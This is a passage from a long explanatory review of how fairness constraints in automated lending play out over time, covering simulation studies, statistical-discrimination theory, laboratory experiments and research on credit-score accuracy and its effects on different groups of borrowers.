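In their main example, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2. An approved applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying therefore contributes 0.693 to the next average, while a refused applicant with the same chance contributes only 0.2. Refusals do a lot of damage here, but none in Liu and colleagues' one-round model. The best fixed cut-off for the group's long-run average is ν/β, or about 0.2, which is far below any cut-off at which the lender would make money. Approving everyone would eventually reduce the average to zero, but only by 1% a round.

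Under any fixed cut-off, a group in this model settles at the same average wherever it starts. Two groups that face the same fixed cut-off therefore end up with the same average. A lender that considers only the current round uses a fixed cut-off (0.8 at an interest rate of 25%), so it does not lead the groups to different averages.

A lender that plans ahead can lead groups to different long-run outcomes. It will lend to a group at a loss if it expects to earn the money back once the group has improved, but not if the group starts too low for the lender to recover the loss. In Williams and Kolter's example, the lender values each round's profit at 60% of the previous round's. Groups that start with an average above 0.76 rise to 0.976, and groups that start lower end at 0.617. Members of the weaker group then need a higher chance of repaying to get a loan than members of the stronger group.

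Williams and Kolter prove that fairness constraints prevent this split in their model, although the groups can become equal by both getting worse. The result covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cut-off for everyone, as long as the lender's interest rate is not extremely high (the limit is 395% with the values above).

All of this happened when they ran the model on the Federal Reserve's credit score data, comparing Black and white borrowers:

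- Without a constraint, the white group became much better off and the Black group stagnated.
- Equal opportunity improved both groups.
- A single cut-off left both groups worse off than any other policy did.
- Demographic parity at first lowered the white group's average, but both groups ended up better off than they had started.

A one-round test would have shown only the harm from demographic parity. That harm differs from the one Liu and colleagues found in the same data, where parity hurt the Black group through too much lending. In Williams and Kolter's model, lenders can hardly lend too much, because lending to someone with an even chance of repaying still helps the group much more than refusing them.

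These results depend on an odd formula in which a loan never raises the average chance of repayment among the people who get it, even if they all repay, because β is at most 1. A group improves only because refused applicants with chances below 0.2 move up to 0.2. The figure of 0.976 also cannot come from the formula as published. In the most favourable case, where everyone is certain either to repay or to default, an average of m becomes 0.99m + 0.2(1 − m), so any average above 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95, would fall when the rule is applied again. The reasoning behind the split is plausible without the exact numbers, since a lender has little reason to invest in a group that will not pay it back. But the example gives little indication of how large or common such splits would be.

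Convergence also requires the lender to judge both groups with equal accuracy. Williams and Kolter show that if it ranks the members of one group less accurately, the groups never become equal, even under a fairness constraint, except in trivial cases.

### When a fairer rule is later better for both sides

A lender that cares about both profit and fairness usually has several rules to choose from. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether the best choices on old data are still good choices after the rule has changed its applicants. To draw up the options, they minimise

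(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on existing applicants, where λ is the weight on fairness. At λ = 0 the lender cares only about profit. The resulting rules form the pre-deployment frontier: on the old data, no rule on it can be improved on one count without getting worse on the other.

They then apply each rule for one round of decisions, update everyone's score, and apply the same rule again to the changed population. A rule is dominated if another rule from the frontier now does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

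Some rules become dominated because of people at the break-even rate. Take someone with a 0.8 chance of repaying, whose chance would rise to 0.9 after repaying a loan. The first loan neither gains nor loses money on average. With probability 0.8 the person repays, and the next loan then has an expected profit of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Making the first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round. With a lender of this kind, the general formula is

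gain = loss on a default × (chance after repaying − break-even rate),

which here is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

If repaying one loan always raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next by 0.1, lending to someone slightly below break-even, with a 0.79 chance of repaying, loses 0.05 on average in the first round and brings in about 0.36 in the next. Lowering the cut-off slightly therefore loses little now and gains much more later. For a lender that adds up both rounds, the break-even rate falls from 0.8 to about 0.76.

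Whether this makes a fairer rule better for both sides depends on how fairness is measured. Valdrighi and colleagues' "Rawlsian" measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Giving it more weight never reduces any group's approvals. With this measure, a rule that puts little or no weight on fairness is worse for both sides than a fairer one whenever lending to disadvantaged applicants on whom the lender expects to break even leaves them, on average, cheaper to serve than refusing them would.

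Their "egalitarian" measure is the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, which is zero under demographic parity. A lender can also close this gap by refusing more people in the advantaged group, and it then loses their future business. The lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must therefore also exceed its loss from the advantaged one, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

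### Results on the credit score data

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the same Federal Reserve data, 12% of them Black and 88% white. A default lost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender broke even at a repayment rate of 0.83. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50, while the researchers varied how many points repaying added. When the lender gave no weight to fairness, the cut-off score was about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants, because Black borrowers repaid less often than white borrowers with the same score.

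| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at the lowest weight that is not |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

These results use the Rawlsian measure, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. The more a repaid loan improves a borrower's score, the further the lender can profitably lower the cut-off.

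With the egalitarian measure, the lender did best in the later round by ignoring fairness altogether. Closing the gap had raised the white cut-off to about 700 at a weight of 0.4, and the business lost from the much larger white group outweighed the gain from Black borrowers. The case for a rule that benefits everyone is therefore strong only when the lender adds approvals for one group without withdrawing them from the other.

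The comparison makes the fairer rules look better than they are in two ways. First, it scores each rule only on the later round, so it omits the lender's losses on the first batch of risky loans. Those losses are small for people just below break-even, but lowering the cut-off from 655 to 580 is a big change. Second, it measures borrowers' outcomes by counting refusals, not changes in score. When repaying adds 75 points, a slightly lower cut-off still brings in people whose scores a loan would raise on average, but a much lower one may bring in people with less than a 2/3 chance of repaying, whose scores would fall on average.

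### Accuracy that improves because borrowers decline

The next-round gain described above comes from borrowers who become more creditworthy. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender measuring success by accuracy can also appear to gain when borrowers become less creditworthy.

Suppose 100 people each have a 0.45 chance of repaying, and the lender counts a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. If it refuses everyone, it is wrong about the 45 who would have repaid, so its accuracy is 55%. If it instead lowers its cut-off to 0.45, it approves them all. About 45 repay and still have a 0.45 chance of repaying, while the other 55 default and their chance falls to 0.15.

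In the next round, the rule approves the 45 again and is wrong about roughly 25 of them. It refuses the 55 and is wrong about roughly 8. Its accuracy has risen to 67%, while the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 0.45 to 0.285. Accuracy rose because the loans made uncertain cases easier to predict.

With equal costs for both kinds of error, the gain in accuracy from approving someone at the cut-off is

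0.5 × (rise in their chance after repaying) + 0.5 × (fall after defaulting) − (fall after being refused).

The middle term means that, other things equal, accuracy improves more when defaults do more damage. The researchers used the credit score data to test an extreme case in which repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less creditworthy and measured accuracy improved. Profit did not improve, because a lender gains nothing from correctly refusing people whom its own loans pushed into default.

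Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. Equal opportunity counts only refusals of people who would have repaid. If a refusal damages people's finances badly enough, many of them would no longer repay a loan, so refusing them again no longer counts and the measure improves. Creager and colleagues describe a related problem in which a model serves one group badly and members of that group leave. Overall accuracy can then rise because fewer of the model's worst cases remain.

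A lender that reports rising accuracy should therefore also report whether its applicants' average chance of repaying has gone up or down.

### Eutopia and the wealth gap

Scores are only a rough guide to welfare, so Palit and colleagues built a simulation, Eutopia, that tracks wealth directly. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women who can borrow repeatedly. The researchers used a standard dataset of US incomes to estimate each person's chance of being a high earner, then converted that chance into starting wealth between $10,000 and $200,000. Men start about $13,000 richer on average.

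The typical loan is $30,000. A borrower who repays gains wealth equal to 17% of the loan, and the lender earns 18% in interest. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan and the borrower's wealth stays the same. Each person's risk of default is between 5% and 25% and never changes. Poorer people have higher risks, but the range is the same for men and women.

The most profitable rule that the researchers tried ignores gender and approves anyone whose true risk of default is below 15.3%, which covers the safest 51% of each group. Men's wealth still grew about nine times as fast as women's. Men started slightly richer, and members of a richer group apply more often in this simulation, so men's lead kept growing. If a lender approves both groups at the same rate, the formula for applications alone moves the ratio of their growth rates towards ten or eleven. The simulated ratios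 for rules of this kind ranged from 8.8 to 10.2. The nine-fold gap is therefore mostly a consequence of that formula and can't be treated as an estimate for real lending.

Palit and colleagues then trained lenders that learn from experience, penalizing some of them for the wealth gap between men and women. The wealth gains below are calculated from the gaps and growth ratios they report.

| Lending rule | Lender's profit (millions) | Men's average gain ($ thousands) | Women's average gain ($ thousands) |
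|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 1.13 | 3,600 | 350 |
| Approve if true default risk is below 15.3% | 8.96 | 1,700 | 190 |
| Learned rule, profit only | 7.50 | 1,490 | 320 |
| Learned rule, wealth gap penalised | 4.91 | 770 | 740 |

The penalty nearly closed the gap, and the lender kept about two thirds of the profit it would have made otherwise. Compared with the profit-only rule, women gained more than twice as much, men gained about half as much, and the average gain across both groups fell by about 16%. Equal opportunity helped much less. The lender soon met that requirement, but men's wealth still grew four times as fast as women's.

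The two-thirds figure is fragile. Palit and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by hand. When the lender adjusted the penalty automatically, its profit fell to 1.30 million. In tests of this automatic version, doubling the strength of the population's response to lending made the final wealth gap nearly five times as large on average, though the results varied widely between runs.

They also argue that a lender needs to model how people will respond to its decisions. When profit was the only aim, a learner that modeled these responses earned 7.50 million, while a similar one that treated the population as fixed earned 1.09 million. But another standard method that also treated the population as fixed did better than the rule in the last row of the table. With a penalty on the wealth gap, it earned 5.26 million and ended with a gap of $8,000 instead of $46,500. The first fixed-population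 learner may therefore have done poorly more because of how it learns than because it ignores people's responses.

### What if defaults made borrowers poorer?

In Eutopia, a loan can make a borrower richer but never poorer. That is why approving everyone produces a far larger total gain in wealth than the other rules in the table, even though some loans go to people with a nearly one-in-four chance of default.

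If a default instead cost the borrower half the value of the loan, through lost collateral, fees or more expensive credit, the average gain from approving everyone would fall from about 14% of each loan to 7%. The riskiest borrowers would gain almost nothing. If a default cost as much as the whole loan, approving everyone would make borrowers slightly poorer on average, though the safest half would still gain about 5% of each loan.

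The ratio between men's and women's growth would probably change less. Both groups face the same risks, so a moderate cost of default would slow their growth by a similar proportion, and men would still apply more often. But if the average loan became harmful, men would lose more than women because they borrow more. Assuming that defaults are harmless therefore explains little of the nine-fold gap, but it may make wide lending look much safer than it is.

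### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in how they compare a loan with a refusal. The last two columns below give the repayment probability above which a loan is profitable for the lender, and the probability above which it is better than a refusal for the borrower or the borrower's group.

| Model | Effect of a loan | Effect of a refusal | Lender's threshold | Borrower's threshold |
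|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +75 points if repaid, −150 if not | None | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | +75 points if repaid, −150 if not | −50 points | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Williams and Kolter | Average chance of repaying falls by 1% | Chance moves to 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Palit and colleagues | +17% of the loan if repaid, no change if not | None | 0.85 | 0 |

The lender's threshold hardly varies, while the borrower's ranges from 0 to 0.67. If the borrower's true threshold is near 0.67, a rule that forces approval rates up can easily lead to loans that harm borrowers. If it is near 0, almost any extra loan helps the borrower, and the only question is who pays for the defaults. None of the researchers estimated the borrower's threshold from data on borrowers' outcomes.

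The studies also differ on whether an early lead lasts. In Williams and Kolter's model, a group's starting point stops mattering under a fixed cut-off, so equal treatment eventually makes groups equal. In Eutopia, wealthier groups apply more, so equal treatment widens the gap between groups. This difference in who applies may also explain why the profit-maximising lender left women far behind in Eutopia but did no long-run harm in D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, where the pool of applicants was fixed.

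Another difference between the models is whether borrowing can make someone a better risk. In Valdrighi and colleagues' model, repaying a loan raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next one, so the lender profits from lending below break-even. In Eutopia, each person's risk is fixed, so a loan that loses money today does not make the same borrower profitable later.

Real borrowers may fit different rows of the table in different markets. For marginal payday borrowers in Britain, getting a loan led to more defaults than being refused one. A small firm that loses an order because it cannot buy stock may be much closer to Williams and Kolter's assumption.

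## How do people change their behaviour in response to a lending rule?

In the models so far, a borrower's chance of repaying changes after a loan or a refusal. It can also change earlier, because what people expect a lender to do affects how much they save, which bills they pay first and whether they apply. The standard analysis of this problem is about jobs. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) asked whether employers who had to promote two groups at equal rates would come to see them as equally capable. They found that employers would in some cases but not in others.

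### A stereotype that confirms itself

In Coate and Loury's model, workers belong to one of two groups, and each worker first decides whether to invest in a skill, for example by studying harder at school. Investing is harder for some workers than for others, but the difficulty is distributed the same way in both groups. An employer then sees the worker's group and a noisy signal of skill, such as a test score, and decides whether to give the worker a better job. The job is worth w to the worker, with or without the skill. The employer gains by promoting a skilled worker and loses by promoting an unskilled one.

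The employer sets a standard s, the lowest signal it will accept. If it believes that few members of a group are skilled, it treats a middling score from that group as probable luck and sets a higher standard. Workers invest only to improve their chance of promotion, so the share who invest is

G(w × [F₀(s) − F₁(s)]).

Here F₀(s) and F₁(s) are the chances that an unskilled and a skilled worker fall below the standard, and G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less. If the standard is so low that everyone passes, or so high that nobody does, having the skill doesn't affect whether a worker passes, so few people invest. The incentive to invest is strongest between these extremes.

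An employer's belief about a group is self-confirming when the share of workers who invest equals the share the employer expected, and more than one belief can be self-confirming. Employers may expect less of one group, hold it to a higher standard and find that fewer of its members invest, even though the groups started out the same. The stereotype is then accurate, but workers and employers would both be better off without it. No single employer can end it, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet.

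### When a quota works and when it fails

Coate and Loury study a quota that makes employers promote both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. In their simplest example, workers take a test and the result is pass, fail or unclear. With the accuracy they suggest, skilled workers pass 70% of the time, unskilled workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Suppose that investment costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that one group makes up 95% of workers.

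Suppose a job is worth 0.55 to a worker, and the employer gains 1 from a skilled worker and loses 1 from an unskilled one. Promoting someone with an unclear result is then worthwhile if at least 40% of the group is skilled. If employers accept unclear results, investing in skills raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 to the worker, so 44% invest, which is enough to justify accepting unclear results. If employers reject unclear results, investing raises the chance from 0 to 70%, so only 38.5% invest, which justifies rejecting them. Employers could therefore accept unclear results from the majority and reject them from the minority.

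A quota now requires employers to promote 55% of the minority instead of 27%. Because the minority is small, the best way for employers to comply is to keep the majority's standard unchanged, accept the minority's unclear results and also promote about 9% of the minority workers who fail. Workers still gain more from investing than they did under the strict standard, so the skilled share rises to 40.1%. Employers can then promote fewer of those who fail, which further strengthens the incentive to invest, and the share rises to 44%. The quota can then end, because employers accept unclear results by choice.

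The second column below changes the payoffs, and the quota fails.

| | Quota ends the stereotype | Quota keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job to the worker | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Employer's gain from a skilled worker | 1 | 2 |
| Employer's loss from an unskilled worker | 1 | 3 |
| Skilled share needed to accept unclear results | 40% | 50% |
| Skilled share of the majority | 44% | 56% |
| Skilled share of the minority before the quota | 38.5% | 49% |
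| Skilled share of the minority under the quota | 44% | 44% |
| Share of failing minority workers promoted in the end | 0% | 21% |

Coate and Loury call the second outcome a patronizing equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that the minority is less skilled, so they use a lower standard for minority workers to fill the quota, which gives those workers less reason to invest. If the government lifts the quota, the minority's promotion rate falls from 65% back to 34%.

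Equal treatment is also possible in the second case, with 56% of each group skilled, but it is unstable. If employers expect only 55% of the minority to be skilled, they promote about 2% of the minority workers who fail so that enough of the group is promoted, and this cuts the group's skilled share to 54.8%. They then have to promote more of those who fail, which cuts the share further. In the first case, a similar mistake corrects itself.

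The quota fails like this only if investment responds strongly to the standard, because the group with the lower standard must end up with the same promotion rate as the other. As a rule of thumb, Coate and Loury suggest that a quota will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about skill, or if the skill is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. Fang and Moro (2010) survey such models in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* and conclude that unequal outcomes typically remain possible under a quota.

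Paying minority workers a bonus for promotion is usually safer, because it strengthens their incentive to invest whatever the standard. In the second case, raising the job's value to them from 0.70 to 0.72 pushes the skilled share just above 50%. Employers then accept unclear results, and the bonus can stop. A large payment to employers can backfire in the same way as a quota, because it also lowers the standard. But if employers promote nobody from a group, a bonus gives its members no incentive to invest, and Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only way to make progress.

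### From jobs to loans

| Job model | Lending | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Better job | Loan | An unskilled worker keeps the wage, but a borrower has to repay |
| Investing in a skill | Training, saving, keeping accounts, paying bills on time | People do most of these things for other reasons too |
| Test result | Credit score | A score depends partly on earlier lenders' decisions |
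| Standard | Cut-off | A lender can charge a risky applicant more instead of refusing |
| Quota | Demographic parity, or a lending quota | A lending quota may set a share of loans, not equal approval rates |

Lending also allows a remedy that Coate and Loury ruled out for jobs, which is to require the same standard for both groups. Both would then have the same reason to invest, and the stereotype would disappear. Coate and Loury ruled this out because an outsider can't see everything an employer relies on, but a regulator can check an automated lending cut-off much more easily. The remedy works only if both groups face the same costs of investing, and a group with less wealth or worse schooling does not. Coate and Loury show that when costs differ and standards are already fairly lenient, even a modest preference can widen the gap in skill.

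Lending payoffs seem at first to make a patronizing outcome more likely. With the same test, if the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, an unclear result is good enough for a loan only if at least about 73% of the group can repay. If the loan is worth 1 to the borrower, 80% of the majority and 70% of the minority invest in becoming able to repay. Under demographic parity, the share of the minority that invests falls to 20%.

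That collapse happens only if default does not harm the borrower. If it does, people have a reason to become able to repay even when approval is almost certain.

| Cost of default to the borrower | Minority able to repay before parity | Minority able to repay under parity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 20% |
| Half of what the loan is worth to them | 70% | 60% |
| Three quarters of what the loan is worth to them | 70% | 80% |

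In the last row, the lender would keep accepting unclear results after the parity requirement was lifted, so the requirement could be temporary. Heavy penalties for default were a reason to worry about easy lending in the one-round model, but here they also stop easy lending from weakening the incentive to prepare. The penalties have this effect only if borrowers foresee them, and the over-optimistic business owners in Bryan and colleagues' Egyptian experiment may not have.

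### A quota only at the start

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reaches a more hopeful result. Workers in its model first enter a temporary job market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. They then move to a permanent market with no quota, where firms hire based on each worker's record of good results. A group's reputation depends on how many of its members have recently done well, and a better reputation makes it easier for the next generation to invest.

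Hu and Chen prove that under this quota the two groups become equal wherever they start, and the quota then stops affecting anyone's decisions. Hiring that ignores group membership doesn't guarantee equality, because the group with the worse reputation faces higher costs, so fewer of its members meet the common standard and its reputation can stay low.

Three assumptions separate this from Coate and Loury's model:

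- Firms see how much each worker has invested. The disadvantaged group faces a lower standard, but a worker who invests nothing still fails it. In Coate and Loury's model, an unskilled worker can win promotion through luck or leniency.
- The quota covers only the first job, so workers still need good results to get the next one.
- Success makes investment cheaper for those who come later. Coate and Loury hold costs fixed, so a temporary quota can have a lasting effect only by changing beliefs.

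The proof also requires that a gap in reputation never produces a larger gap in the next generation's qualifications, which Hu and Chen state without deriving. Suppose a 20-point gap in qualifications leads to a 10-point gap in good results. If the gap in results then leads to a 10-point gap in the next generation's qualifications, inequality halves each generation. If it leads to a 30-point gap, because poor results badly damage a group's schools and contacts, inequality grows despite the quota.

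The closest equivalent in lending would be to offer small first loans at equal rates and then apply an ordinary cut-off to larger ones. Borrowers would have to repay the first loan to get the second, so an easy start would weaken their incentives less. But a lender can't observe preparation directly, so some patronizing could remain in the first round.

### Laboratory tests

*Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model with people as the workers and a computer as the firms. The experiment easily reproduced most features of the equilibrium in which a quota ends the stereotype. Where the theory predicted a patronizing equilibrium, the workers invested more than predicted, according to *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018). That would tend to prevent a patronizing equilibrium,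 which requires people to invest less when success becomes easier.

The incentive problem did appear in a 2013 experiment with a similar design by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd. Dianat and colleagues report that workers in that experiment invested significantly more after a quota had ended than while it was in force. A computer made the firms' choices in both experiments, so neither could show whether human employers would change their minds about a group.

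Dianat and colleagues had 268 people play both roles, worker and firm, across 15 sessions. In each round a worker chose whether to invest and a firm chose whether to hire, without seeing each other's choice. Hiring paid if the worker was at least two-thirds likely to have invested. For the first ten rounds, investing cost "purple" workers three times as much as "green" workers. The costs were then equal for the rest of the session, but over the next ten rounds firms still hired 87% of green workers and only 57% of purple workers. Among green workers, 86% invested, compared with 61% of purple workers. The hiring gap was clear in 12 of the 15 sessions. In the other three, equal costs removed most or all of it.

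The researchers then paid firms a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and later withdrew it. These are the hiring rates in the 12 sessions.

| | Subsidy of 200 for 10 rounds | Subsidy of 900 for 10 rounds | Subsidy of 200 for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple workers, before | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| Purple workers, during | 70% | 86% | 98% |
| Purple workers, after | 42% | 47% | 76% |
| Green workers, after | 72% | 93% | 94% |

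The subsidies worked while they were in place, but the gains from the two short ones did not last. The largest subsidy made hiring the better choice even if the worker had certainly not invested, but after it ended, it did no better than the small one. After the long subsidy, purple workers' hiring rate was about 9 points higher than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The firms' beliefs help explain the relapse. In the small, short subsidy treatment, firms' average estimate of the chance that a purple worker had invested was 49% before the subsidy, 58% during it and 51% afterwards. The subsidy lowered the break-even chance from two thirds to a half, so a belief of 58% justified hiring only during the subsidy. In the long treatment, the average estimate rose from 66% to 87% and was still 83% after the subsidy ended.

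This game can't produce a patronizing equilibrium, because a worker who is sure of the job gains by investing. The game shows that a temporary preference can fail even when it strengthens the incentive to invest, if it ends before firms change their beliefs about workers. The running averages participants saw may have slowed that change, since they covered every earlier round, including those in which purple workers had faced higher costs. A lender that trains its model on many years of old loans could also be slow to recognize a change in borrowers' behaviour.

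### People who stop applying

People who expect a refusal have no reason to invest or to apply. When they don't apply, the selective labels problem gets worse, because the lender has no record of them. Eutopia assumes that richer groups apply more often, but the lender's own decisions can also make the pool of applicants unequal.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, model this with a simple count:

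people next period = people now × share who stay + newcomers.

If 100 newcomers join each group every period, a group that keeps 90% of its members settles at 1,000 people, and one that keeps 80% settles at 500. The smaller group then supplies a third of the data. A lender that minimises total errors will fit its rule mainly to the larger group, so it makes more mistakes about the smaller one. If, as a result, 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group stay each period, the groups move towards 2,000 and 333 people, and the smaller group's share of the data falls towards 14%.

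Zhang and colleagues prove that, starting from a small pool of users, this drift continues in the same direction. Using a common cut-off, demographic parity or equal opportunity does not stop it. The proof covers people who leave because the model makes too many errors about their group, or because it does too little to separate the group's qualified members from its unqualified ones. In the first case, the remedy is to equalise the groups' error rates, because people then leave each group at the same rate.

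The fairness criterion therefore has to match the reason people leave. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in lending, people may leave because they are refused, although their proofs don't cover this case. By the same logic, demographic parity would keep the groups in balance if every refusal were equally discouraging, and equal opportunity would do so if the only refused applicants who gave up were those who could have repaid.

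In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who react both to their own refusals and to other people's. Each person has ten contacts, eight of them from their own group. Anyone who could not repay leaves after one refusal, while someone who could repay gives up after two in a row. Any refused applicant also gives up if their contacts from their own group are refused more often than those from the other group.

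| Lender's rule | Accuracy in round 5 | Still applying in round 5 | Gap between groups in round 2 | Gap between groups in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 73.4% | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Equal opportunity | 69.0% | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Demographic parity | 68.5% | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 68.3% | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

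The last rule requires that a person's chance of later approval be the same as if they belonged to the other group. The lender with no fairness criterion was the most accurate, but it drove away the most applicants, disproportionately those from the disadvantaged group. Its long-run treatment of the two groups also looked more equal than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave. Dankloff and colleagues call this survivorship bias, since many of the people the lender had treated badly had left and were no longer counted.

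The size of these effects depends heavily on the set-up. People who can't repay leave after a single refusal, which helps explain why more than three quarters of applicants have left by the fifth round under every rule. One group's finances also improve automatically by five times as much per round as the other's, whatever the lender does, so some of the long-run inequality comes from the set-up itself.

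In Bakker and colleagues' US records, lower-scoring groups applied for credit more often than others, with no general sign that they stopped seeking it. However, those records cover the whole market, while the simulations follow a single lender. Someone who gives up on a bank and turns to a payday lender disappears from the bank's data but is still looking for credit.

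## Who gains when credit scores become more accurate?

A more accurate credit score usually helps borrowers as well as lenders. The lender can approve good payers it used to refuse and turn away people a loan would have harmed. But some people get loans, or cheap loans, only because lenders can't tell them apart from safer customers, and a better score can leave them worse off.

### Splitting people who used to look alike

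Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, and the lender correctly expects 70 of them to repay. A better score might reveal that 50 of them have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 50% chance. The average is still 70%. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, call a new score a refinement of an old one if, among people whose old prediction was v, the new predictions average v. A refinement therefore can't raise some people's predicted chance of repaying without lowering other people's.

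The effect on borrowers depends on where the cut-off falls. The table uses the lender from the earlier examples, with its cut-off of 0.8, and the same score changes of +75 for repaying and −150 for defaulting.

| Old prediction for 100 applicants | What the new score reveals | Lender's profit, before and after | Average change in applicants' scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 at 0.9, 50 at 0.5 | 0, then 25 | 0, then +26 |
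| 0.82 | 80 at 0.92, 20 at 0.42 | 10, then 48 | +35, then +46 |
| 0.85 | 50 at 0.95, 50 at 0.75 | 25, then 37.5 | +41, then +32 |

Applicants with an old prediction of 0.70 gain because half of them can now borrow. Those at 0.82 gain on average because the lender stops making 20 loans that mostly end in default. Those at 0.85 do worse, while the lender's profit rises. The lender now refuses 50 people with a 0.75 chance of repaying because loans to them lose money, even though the loans would raise their scores on average. Greater accuracy lowers applicants' welfare only when the lender refuses people whose chance of repaying is above the borrower's break-even rate but below the lender's.

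Garg and colleagues prove that at any fixed approval rate, a refinement lets a lender approve at least as many of the people who would repay and no more of those who would default. They also prove that a lender can use the extra information to narrow the gap between groups, or to improve the effect on borrowers, without losing profit. A lender that only wants profit has no reason to do either. In the 0.85 case, the lender could keep lending to all 100 applicants and earn the same 25 as before.

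### How many people have the wrong score?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used US credit score with their own machine-learning model, which used 79 facts from each of a million households' credit files at the bureau Experian. The model combined a neural network with gradient boosting, a method that adds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later, repeating this for quarters between 2006 and 2016.

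A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The credit score's AUC was 0.856, and the model's was 0.906.

Lenders sort scores into five bands, from Deep Subprime to Super Prime. The model put 41% of people in a different band from the one their credit score gave them, including 70% of those just below Prime. That figure only measures disagreement between two rankings, but what people did afterwards mostly supported the model. These are the people whose credit score made them Subprime:

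| Band according to the model | Share of people with a Subprime score | Share who defaulted within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Subprime | 15% | 92% |
| Subprime | 53% | 48% |
| Near Prime | 22% | 17% |
| Prime | 10% | 8% |

Overall, 44% of these borrowers defaulted, so a lender that judged them as a single group and required at least an 80% chance of repayment would refuse them all. Yet almost a third belonged to smaller groups that repaid more than 80% of the time. Being in the wrong band matters because it can affect access to credit. After adjusting for age and location, about 17% of Subprime borrowers who applied for a credit card soon had a new one, compared with 34% of Prime applicants.

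The same data also contain people who would lose. Among those with a Prime score, the model placed about 4% in the Subprime band, and 26% of them defaulted. With a 0.74 chance of repaying, they would fall between the borrower's break-even rate and the lender's cut-off. (Default here means falling 90 days behind on any debt, so these rates are only a rough guide to how people would treat one new loan.)

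### Which groups move up?

Accuracy improved most for the people whose credit scores had been least accurate. For the poorest fifth, the AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.855, and for people in mostly Black or Hispanic postcodes it rose from 0.802 to 0.881. For everyone else, it rose by 0.04 or 0.05.

Albanesi and Vamossy also compared each person's percentile in the two rankings. Low-income people who went on to repay moved up by about 6 percentiles. The regression coefficients add up to a drop of less than 1 percentile for low-income people who went on to default, compared with more than 6 for other defaulters. The model gave less weight than the credit score does to length of credit history and recent applications for credit, which both count against young and poor borrowers.

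The evidence on mortgages is less favourable. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses US mortgage data to compare default predictions from logistic regression, a traditional statistical model, with those from a random forest, a machine-learning model. The random forest's predictions were more accurate for every group, but they were less likely to lower the estimated risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white and Asian borrowers. In a simple model of competing lenders, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

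This could happen in two ways even if the model is not given anyone's race. The model could infer race from other data, which the researchers call triangulation, or it could fit the true pattern of risk more closely, which they call flexibility. They attribute most of the effect to flexibility. Suppose true default rates are 10%, 4% and 4% for people on low, middle and high incomes, with equal numbers of each. A straight line fitted to these figures predicts 9%, 6% and 3%. A flexible model corrects all three, so predicted risk rises for people on low incomes and falls for those in the middle. A group with more members on low incomes then fares worse, even though the model has no information about group membership, so forbidding lenders to use race would not prevent this.

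Albanesi and Vamossy's results for mortgage holders, whose race they could observe directly, are consistent with this. Mortgage holders fell by an average of about 5 percentiles in the new ranking, because having a mortgage had inflated their credit scores, and Black and Hispanic mortgage holders fell by about 1 percentile more than the rest. So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Minority borrowers as a whole may gain from better prediction while those who already have mortgages lose a little, and a study of only mortgage holders leaves out the people with the most to gain.

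### Thin files

A score can be right on average for a group and still do little to distinguish who in that group will repay. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example in which a lender can predict perfectly who will repay in one group but can only assign everyone in the other a 0.5 chance of repaying. With a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves everyone in the first group who would repay and no one in the second, even though half of the second group would repay.

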